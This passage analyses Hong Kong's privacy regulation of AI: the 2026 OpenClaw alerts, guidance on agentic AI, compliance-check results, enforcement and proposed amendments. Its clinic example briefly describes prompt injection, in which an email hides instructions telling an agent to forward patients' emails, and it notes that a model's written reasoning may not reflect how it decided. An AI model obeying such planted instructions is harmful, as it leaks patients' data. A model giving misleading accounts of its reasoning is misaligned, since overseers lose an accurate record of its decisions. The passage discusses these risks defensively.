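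### The March 2026 alert on OpenClaw

A chatbot usually gets only the data someone gives it, whereas an agent can fetch data itself. OpenClaw is an open-source agent platform that became popular in early 2026. Users connect it to an AI model of their choice and send it instructions through a messaging app, according to The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026). Hong Kong's computer emergency response team warned about such platforms on 12 March in HKPC's *OpenClaw popularity conceals major cybersecurity risks* (2026), telling organisations to check any high-risk action an agent suggests before carrying it out.

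The privacy commissioner's alert came four days later. PCPD (2026) identified three risks: agents have wide access to files, emails and passwords by default, design flaws can expose everything an agent is connected to, and add-ons can contain malicious code. An agent might also misread an instruction and delete all of a user's emails. PCPD advised users to grant agents only the access they need, download the latest official version, isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, check add-ons before installing them and keep reassessing the risks.

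### The August 2026 guidance on agents

On 25 August 2026 the commissioner expanded the alert into a supplement to the Model Framework, titled *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI*. PCPD (2026) defines agentic AI as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own. Such a system combines a foundation model with tools such as databases, memory and a computer's operating system, and can carry out multi-step tasks for its user.

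The commissioner's position is that AI agents are not legal persons, so an organisation remains accountable under the Ordinance for personal data that its agent handles. The Ordinance defines a data user as a *person* who controls the data, so software cannot be a data user. The position matters most under DPP 3, which lacks the "all practicable steps" qualification in the principles on accuracy and security. An organisation that took those steps may not be in breach of those two principles when its agent makes a mistake. But if a clinic's agent uses patients' data for a new purpose without their consent, the clinic may be in breach of DPP 3 even if it configured the agent carefully.

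Accountability is harder to divide among suppliers because one company may provide the model, another the agent software and a third the add-ons. Reed Smith's *Hong Kong's new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy* advises organisations to work out each provider's role and write it into the contract.

The guidance describes five risks. Three come from the March alert: extensive access, system vulnerabilities, and unsafe plugins or skills (add-ons that give an agent new abilities). The fourth, *function creep*, is new. An agent combines data from many sources, and some systems also use it to train models, so data can end up being used for purposes other than the one for which the organisation collected it. The fifth risk arises when several agents work together, because errors can spread between them. If one misreads a patient's date of birth, a second may open the wrong file and a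 third may send a reminder to a stranger. Long chains of agents also make it harder for people to find and correct their data.

The nine recommendations mix duties and advice, as in the earlier documents:

| Recommendation | What the Ordinance requires | What the commissioner adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid excessive collection | Collect only what the purpose needs (DPP 1) | Ringfence the information and systems the agent can reach |
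| 2. Be transparent | State purposes and recipients (DPP 1); publish data policies (DPP 5) | Mention agentic AI in notices; consider stating where the data is held |
| 3. Ensure accuracy | Take all practicable steps (DPP 2) | Chain of thought, retrieval, fine-tuning, human review |
| 4. Limit retention | Keep data no longer than necessary (DPP 2) | Set maximum periods, including for the agent's memory |
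| 5. Prevent new uses | Get consent for a new purpose (DPP 3) | Define the agent's purposes and when people must oversee it |
| 6. Keep data secure | Take all practicable steps (DPP 4) | Minimum access, isolation, checked add-ons, guardrails, logs |
| 7. Uphold access and correction | Answer requests (DPP 6) | Choose systems designed to support these rights |
| 8. Keep assessing risks | No separate duty | Test before use; keep a human in the loop for significant decisions |
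| 9. Assign responsibility and train staff | Control processors' retention and security (DPPs 2 and 4) | Governance structure with enough resources and authority |

In the second recommendation, the commissioner presents disclosure of agentic AI as a way to comply with DPP 1. But her own summary of that principle does not include the technology used, so mentioning the agent is better read as good practice than as a legal requirement.

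Recommendations 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 also apply to individuals who use agents to process personal data. Some of these individuals have no legal duty to follow the data protection principles, because section 52 of the Ordinance exempts data that an individual holds only to manage personal, family or household affairs.

Linklaters thinks the guidance shows what the commissioner regards as compliant behaviour. The firm also thinks that agents are hard to reconcile with the principles on accuracy, security and purpose, and may raise problems that existing privacy frameworks don't adequately address.

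### The security checklist and its mainland source

An annex turns the advice into 31 items across five stages:

- **Evaluation:** define the purposes for which the agent will process personal data, and reject products with unreasonable security risks.
- **Preparation:** update privacy notices, get the software from official channels, choose a suitable model and train staff.
- **Deployment:** turn on logging, restrict what the agent can reach, withhold administrator rights and define high-risk operations in advance.
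- **Use:** review the agent's long-term memory by hand, remove unused skills and old conversations, back up important data and follow up alerts.
- **Uninstallation:** stop the agent, export any data worth keeping and clean up the system it ran on.

The commissioner referred to a mainland Chinese standard on deploying and using AI agents when preparing this list, and she also cites the standard in her definition of agentic AI. The national standards committee TC260 issued it on 1 July 2026 after opening a consultation on 31 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) describes almost the same five stages, ending in "suspension".

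Referring to the standard does not make it binding in Hong Kong. Reed Smith considers the mainland's approach more prescriptive and more strongly enforced. It advises companies that operate in both places to use the mainland standard as a baseline and add Hong Kong's requirements. Some of the Hong Kong items are too vague to check, such as "strengthen security protections for personal and sensitive data".

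### An agent in a clinic's inbox

If the clinic now buys an agent to answer its email and book appointments, it has to decide which settings would follow the commissioner's recommendations, because she gives no example like this.

The clinic should first limit what the agent can read. To book an appointment, the agent needs the bookings mailbox, the free slots in the calendar, and enough contact details to recognise a patient. It doesn't need medical records, bills, the doctors' own mailboxes or a browser with saved passwords. The clinic should give it a separate account with no administrator rights. Patients will still describe their symptoms in emails, so the agent will handle health data however tightly the clinic restricts its access. A booking form that asks only for a name, a telephone number and a preferred time would reduce the amount of health data it receives.

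The agent's memory needs a time limit. The agent has to keep an exchange until the appointment is settled, and the clinic might delete the agent's copy 30 days after the visit, since the clinic's own system records the appointment. A note that Mrs Lee prefers mornings may be worth keeping longer, but a note that she asked about a pregnancy test is not. Staff should regularly check the long-term memory for notes like the second. The contract should also stop the supplier from training its models on patients' emails.

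The agent could send confirmations, reminders and directions on its own, as long as the address matches the one on file. Test results and medical advice should come from staff.

The commissioner recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Her examples are sending personal data to third parties, permanently deleting it and changing system settings. At the clinic, a person would approve any reply to an insurer that asks whether a patient attended, any permanent deletion of emails, and any change to what the agent can access.

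She also wants a human in the loop for decisions that may significantly affect someone, and these can be hard to recognise. If a patient emails about chest pain and the agent offers him the next free slot, nine days away, it has made a medical decision while appearing to do a clerical task. The safest rule is to pass every email that mentions symptoms to staff at once, although that could be much of a clinic's email.

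Anyone can email the clinic, and a message could contain hidden instructions telling the agent to forward other patients' emails, an attack called *prompt injection*. The commissioner recommends "guardrails" in general terms but does not name this attack. Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks*, which compares the March alert with other regulators' advice, lists safeguards against prompt injection among the measures recommended elsewhere. Requiring approval before data goes to a third party would help, because the agent could not then forward the emails on its own.

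Some security agencies are more cautious about AI agents than Hong Kong's commissioner. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from several agencies. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports their advice that agents should ideally do only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a limit the commissioner does not set. Answering questions about opening hours would qualify, but reading patients' emails probably would not.

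### Approvals, logs and chain of thought

Every approval uses up some of the time the agent saves. If the clinic gets 100 emails a day and the receptionist takes a minute to check each reply, she spends an hour and 40 minutes a day checking. At ten seconds each, she needs only about 17 minutes, but she is probably no longer reading the replies properly. Too many approvals can therefore weaken oversight as well as slow the work down.

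The commissioner says supervision should be proportionate, depending on the purpose, the sensitivity of the data, the possible effect on people and whether the action can be reversed. Reversibility is the most useful of these factors because the clinic can change it. If the agent can only move emails to a folder that staff empty each month, a mistaken deletion does little harm, so deletions need no advance approval. Reed Smith says organisations must decide for themselves how much authority to give an agent and suggests requiring approval for higher-risk or irreversible decisions, but it doesn't estimate how many requests one person can check well.

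Logging an agent's activity can also conflict with protecting patients' data. The commissioner suggests recording an agent's operations, their times, the tools used, the data accessed and the reasons for decisions. Some of the guidelines that Freshfields describes go further and call for companies to log and review *all* agent activity. A log that copied every email would be a second archive of patients' health data that thieves could steal. The clinic can avoid most of this risk by recording that the agent opened message 4,512 and booked a slot, without copying the text. It then needs a deletion date for the log. The commissioner recommends maximum retention periods but suggests no figure. If the period is very short, the log could be deleted before a patient complains about a misdirected email, which might take weeks.

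Her advice on accuracy is weaker. Among the ways to reduce invented or inaccurate personal data, she lists *chain of thought*, which means getting a model to work through a problem in intermediate steps. Linklaters repeats the suggestion without comment. The technique can help with reasoning, such as working out which slots meet a patient's three conditions, and many current models use it without being asked. But it supplies no new facts, so an agent that has the wrong date of birth can still pick the wrong patient, however carefully it reasons.

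The written steps are also an unreliable record of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. They may contain new personal data, such as a guess that a patient is pregnant, which the clinic would then store in its log. To avoid mixing up patients, the agent should look up the patient's details in the clinic's own system and ask a person when two records could match.

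## Compliance checks and enforcement, 2023 to 2026

Since August 2023, the commissioner's office has carried out three rounds of *compliance checks*, which are reviews of how selected organisations handle personal data. During these checks, the office asks whether the organisations follow the commissioner's advice on AI, though she cannot order them to follow it.

### What a compliance check is

PCPD normally begins a check or an investigation when it finds that an organisation's practices may not comply with the Ordinance, according to its annual report for 2023-24. An older annual report, *Monitoring Compliance Embracing Challenges*, describes the usual outcome of a check as a letter that points out the deficiency and, if necessary, advises the organisation to correct it. PCPD opened 435 checks of all kinds in 2025, up from 400 in 2024.

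The Ordinance has no section on compliance checks. The power to carry them out most likely comes from section 8, which tasks the commissioner with monitoring and supervising compliance and lets her do whatever that requires. In a formal investigation, she can demand documents and summon witnesses, and only an investigation can lead to an enforcement notice. A check therefore seems to depend on the organisation cooperating under the threat of an investigation.

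The AI rounds were closer to surveys. The office said it wanted to understand how organisations use AI and how this affects privacy, and did not say it suspected any of them of a breach.

### The three rounds

The first round of compliance checks ran from August 2023 to February 2024, before the Model Framework existed. PCPD's *Implications of the Development or Use of Artificial Intelligence on Personal Data* (2024) covers 28 organisations in sectors such as finance, retail, education and government. Some used AI to assess job candidates' performance in interviews, a use the commissioner lists as potentially high-risk.

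The second round began in February 2025 and covered 60 organisations. The results appeared that May in PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2025). The third round began in January 2026 and again covered 60 organisations, but added accounting, logistics, property management, technology, and food and beverage firms. The office published the findings on 19 May in *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026).

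| Finding | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 21 of 28 | 48 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Handled personal data through AI | 10 of 21 | 24 of 48 | 24 of 57 |
| Gave people a collection statement | 10 of 10 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Mentioned AI in that statement | – | 7 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Kept personal data collected through AI | 9 of 10 | 19 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Assessed privacy impact beforehand | 8 of 10 | 20 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
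| Kept a human in the loop | – | 10 of 12 | 19 of 24 |
| Had a committee or officer for AI | 19 of 21 | 19 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Held regular audits or assessments | – | 11 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Had AI policies | – | 15 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Discussed AI at board level | – | 19 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Had a staff policy on generative AI | – | – | 17 of 24 |
| Trained staff on AI | – | 18 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

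A dash means the office published no figure. The 2025 figure for human oversight covers only organisations that had consulted the Model Framework. The office reported it as 10 organisations, or about 83%, which implies a total of 12. In 2026, the five organisations without a human in the loop all used human-in-command.

No round found a contravention of the Ordinance.

### How far the figures can be trusted

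In the 2026 round, 95% of the organisations used AI, but this figure does not represent Hong Kong as a whole. The Productivity Council's telephone survey in autumn 2024 found that 21% of enterprises used AI in their operations, while the commissioner's second round, a few months later, found that 80% of the organisations it covered used AI. Size probably explains much of the gap, since half of the organisations in the 2026 round had more than 500 employees. The office does not explain in any of the three published accounts how it chose the organisations.

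In its published findings, the privacy commissioner's office does not explain how it verified organisations' answers. It reports that organisations "conducted" tests or "implemented" security measures, but not whether its staff inspected any system or read any policy. "No contravention" may therefore mean only that the office did not come across one. The office also does not say in the findings whether any organisation had used personal data for a new purpose without consent, which is the most awkward legal question for AI.

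Most of the governance results cover only the 24 organisations that handled personal data through AI. The 2026 report gives almost no information on governance at the other 33 AI users, because the office counted them as not handling personal data through AI. That count would miss any chatbot use that employees had not disclosed.

In a group of 24, each organisation accounts for about four percentage points. The 17-point rise in regular audits between 2025 and 2026 therefore represents four organisations, and the 13-point fall in AI policies represents three. The mix of organisations also changed. The number of banks and other finance firms fell from ten to six, beauty firms from eight to two, and retailers from nine to five, while 13 organisations came from the new sectors. The number of organisations with fewer than 100 employees rose from 17 to 22. The reports don't say whether any organisation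 took part in both rounds.

Some of these changes could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, two groups of 24 drawn at random from the same pool would differ by three or more in AI policies over half the time, and by four or more in audits nearly two times in five. The fall in board discussions, from 19 to 13, is larger, but a gap of at least that size would still appear about one time in eight. The groups were probably not random draws, which makes the comparison even weaker.

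The fall in the number of organisations retaining data, from 19 to seven, is too large to put down to chance, but it may be partly a matter of definition. The 2026 report separates 11 organisations that both collected and used personal data through AI from 13 that only used it. Those 13 had no data collected through AI to keep. The seven that kept data came from sectors that also appear among the 11. If all seven belonged to that group, 64% of the organisations that collected data through AI kept it. The 2025 report has no such split, so nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from organisations deleting more data.

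### Two readings of the 2026 results

In her statement on the third round (PCPD, 2026), Commissioner Chung praised the organisations' collection statements, retention periods and security measures, and said that their human oversight and audits "demonstrated prudence in the application of AI across various sectors". In a radio interview summarised in PCPD's *Reaching Out to the Community* (2026), her assistant commissioner, Alex Chan, noted that every organisation that kept data had set a retention period, and took this as a sign of greater awareness of privacy. But all 19 organisations that kept data in 2025 had also set one.

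In *Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data Completes its 2026 AI Compliance* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that audits, training and incident planning had improved, but finds that several governance measures "appear to be weakening". AI policies and board discussion declined in a year when more organisations adopted AI, which the firm calls a "concerning trend".

The commissioner's office published both declines only in the annex, not in the report's main observations or the table that compares the two years. On policies, the office had some reason to call the overall results "similar", because in each year 22 of the 24 organisations either had AI policies or planned to write them, although planning a policy is much easier than having one. The board figures may not be comparable, because the 2025 report gives one figure for organisations that had a governance structure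 and held board discussions, whereas the 2026 report counts the two separately.

Mayer Brown could have found better evidence in the charts on security. The number of organisations that used penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, fell from 20 to 11. The report still describes security as unchanged, because all 24 organisations had measures that the office considered appropriate. A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although one or two large changes are usually expected when so many measures are compared. Small firms that buy a finished chatbot may also leave such testing to the supplier.

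Neither reading has strong support as a claim about trends, and the 2026 figures on their own are more informative. Half of the organisations that handled personal data through AI had no AI policy. Seven of the 24 let staff use generative AI without a policy on it, and two of those seven had no plan to write one.

Mayer Brown is most optimistic about human oversight. In 2026, all the organisations that had consulted the Model Framework kept a human in the loop, up from 83%, and the firm concludes that the framework is having "a real influence". But two organisations accounted for the earlier shortfall, and careful organisations may be more likely to read the framework. The office also didn't report how risky the systems were or how often reviewers changed an outcome, so the figures can't show whether the reviewers were in control.

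### Enforcement cases involving AI

The commissioner has used her formal powers in at least one case that involved training AI. In May 2024 she served an enforcement notice on Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to verify that they were human, and ordered it to stop scanning faces and irises in Hong Kong. Her investigation had found several breaches of the data protection principles. One was that the project kept images for up to ten years to train its AI verification models, which she considered too long under DPP 2. She could issue the notice under the rules about personal data, without an AI statute, but it did not cover whether the models were accurate or fair.

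The commissioner's office took a softer approach to LinkedIn, which had begun using members' data to train generative AI by default. LinkedIn paused this for Hong Kong users in October 2024, after the office made inquiries. On 30 October 2025, the office announced that LinkedIn would start using personal data for training on 3 November. The office publicised no enforcement notice in either year, so it appears to have relied on inquiries and publicity. This left no formal answer on whether the default setting complies with DPP 3, which requires express consent if training is a new purpose. A user who never opens the settings page has not obviously given that consent.

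The commissioner's criminal powers are narrower. Since the 2021 amendment, she has been able to investigate and prosecute doxxing. In July 2025 her office opened a criminal investigation into a University of Hong Kong student accused of using AI to make indecent images of women. The doxxing offences concern disclosing personal data without consent, while intending harm or being reckless about it, so someone who makes such an image but shows it to nobody would probably not commit one.

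### The sandbox for schools

The commissioner's newest project offers help instead of enforcement. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office and Digital Policy Office Collaborate to Launch the Safeguarding* (2026) describes a "sandbox" that her office and the government's Digital Policy Office launched on 6 July 2026 for publicly funded primary and secondary schools that want to adopt AI. It has room for 15 schools and lasts six months, but may be extended by six more.

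PCPD's AI sandbox for schools does not relax any rules, although regulators often use the word "sandbox" for schemes that relax some during a trial. The *Safeguarding Personal Data AI Sandbox Framework* states that schools remain responsible for complying with the Ordinance, and that the commissioner's advice does not prevent her from taking enforcement action later. Each school can ask for up to three rounds of privacy advice and gets five free seminar places and technical help from two public bodies, but it pays for the AI product. The products must already be on the market, so the scheme is for ordinary uses such as chatbots, adaptive learning and administration, not for testing experimental systems.

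According to the headline of 香港商報's *私隱專員公署與數字辦合辦「沙盒」簡介會 近300中小學校長及教師參與* (2026), nearly 300 principals and teachers attended the briefing. Applications closed on 30 October, and successful schools should hear within three months, so the selection may not be known until the end of January 2027. The criteria favour schools that are ready for AI and committed to privacy, so the scheme may produce useful examples but will reveal less about schools that are struggling with either. Each participant must submit a final report that includes the privacy problems it met.

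### Proposals to amend the Ordinance

Stronger powers have been under discussion for almost seven years. A consultation paper in January 2020 proposed mandatory notification of data breaches, retention policies, administrative fines linked to turnover and direct regulation of data processors. The 2021 amendment included none of these, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Hong Kong, SAR*. Kong reports that the government shelved the reform again in 2024 because it feared harming business. Erick Tsang, then the minister responsible, had suggested introducing the changes in phases. In The Standard's *Government proposes reforms to Personal Data Privacy Ordinance amid rising breaches*, he says penalties should deter offenders without hurting local firms too much in a sluggish economy.

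A wave of hacking in autumn 2026 changed the politics of data protection. The commissioner received 339 reports of data breaches between January and 29 November, about 51% more than in the same period of 2025, including 122 since the start of October (财新网, *香港黑客入侵个案猛增 港府拟引入资料外泄罚款机制*, 2026). Hacking caused 165 of the 339 (李, *香港连续发生数十起黑客攻击致用户资料外泄事件，特区政府拟设强制通报及罚款机制*, 2026). Sun Dong, the minister for technology, blamed AI agents that scan for weaknesses around the clock, which he said had cut the time needed to break into a network from weeks or months to under half an hour.

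On 30 November the government announced 18 measures, including changes to the Ordinance. The commissioner's proposals, as 李 sets them out, would:

- require organisations and their contractors to report a breach to her within a fixed time, and to tell the people affected
- require organisations to have a policy on how long they keep personal data
- let her investigate data processors directly, serve enforcement notices on them and fine them
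- introduce administrative fines, which she could impose without a criminal conviction, and review the existing criminal fines

These are still proposals. Officials will consult the Legislative Council's constitutional affairs panel on 21 December 2026. The announcement specified neither a deadline for reporting nor the size of the fines (森焱, 2026, *港府擬強制通報個人資料外洩 受影響市民須獲通知*). Lawmaker Johnny Ng (吳傑莊) wants a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties that vary with the case (陳, 2026, *吳傑莊倡強制通報資料外洩限72小時*).

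The proposals would affect AI, though none is specifically about it. Suppliers would probably see the largest change. An AI company that processes customer records for a bank, for example, would answer to the commissioner as well as to the bank. A retention policy would have to cover training sets and an agent's memory if they contain personal data. The proposals would not help an applicant whom a ranking tool rejected, since they include no right to an explanation or to human review.

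### Is voluntary guidance enough?

The office reported that all 24 organisations in the 2026 round of compliance checks met their legal duties on notices, privacy policies and security. They followed optional measures less consistently. Nearly five years after the 2021 Guidance, nine of the 24 had not consulted any of the commissioner's AI guidance, although seven of the nine planned to.

All 24 organisations had assessed the risks of their AI systems, and 23 had tested them before use, although they had no separate legal duty to do either. Both steps protect the organisation as well as the public, because a faulty system is expensive. Only seven organisations told people in their collection statements that AI would process their data, the same number as in 2025. This disclosure does less for the organisation. Voluntary guidance may therefore work well only where it also serves an organisation's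 own interests. If so, rules on disclosure, explanations and human review are the strongest candidates for legislation.

Pressure for tougher enforcement has so far concentrated on data breaches. *Fine firms for data breaches, Hong Kong cybersecurity experts urge* (Yau, 2026) reports that experts called in July 2026 for fines on companies that leak data. On AI, the government still favours guidance. At the launch of the sandbox, Daniel Cheung, the acting commissioner for digital policy, said that safety must steer AI development and that the government attaches great importance to managing the risks, and he named "relevant frameworks and guidelines" as the means. Chung spoke of "fostering innovation grounded in trust and security", and her office has completed three rounds of compliance checks without finding a contravention.

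That record is a weak defence of the current approach. The checks looked for breaches of a law that has no general rule on automated decisions, so they could not have found a contravention when an organisation refused to explain such a decision. The concern about costs is more serious, particularly for small firms, but it is an argument about which duties to impose and on whom. A rule limited to high-risk uses would not cover most office chatbots.

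The commissioner could also, without a new statute, turn the parts of her AI guidance that explain the Ordinance into an approved code of practice, as her office has done for human resources. A code would carry more weight in legal proceedings than the Model Framework does. It could not create a right to human review, but it could settle narrower questions, such as when training a model counts as a new purpose and what a collection statement should say about AI.
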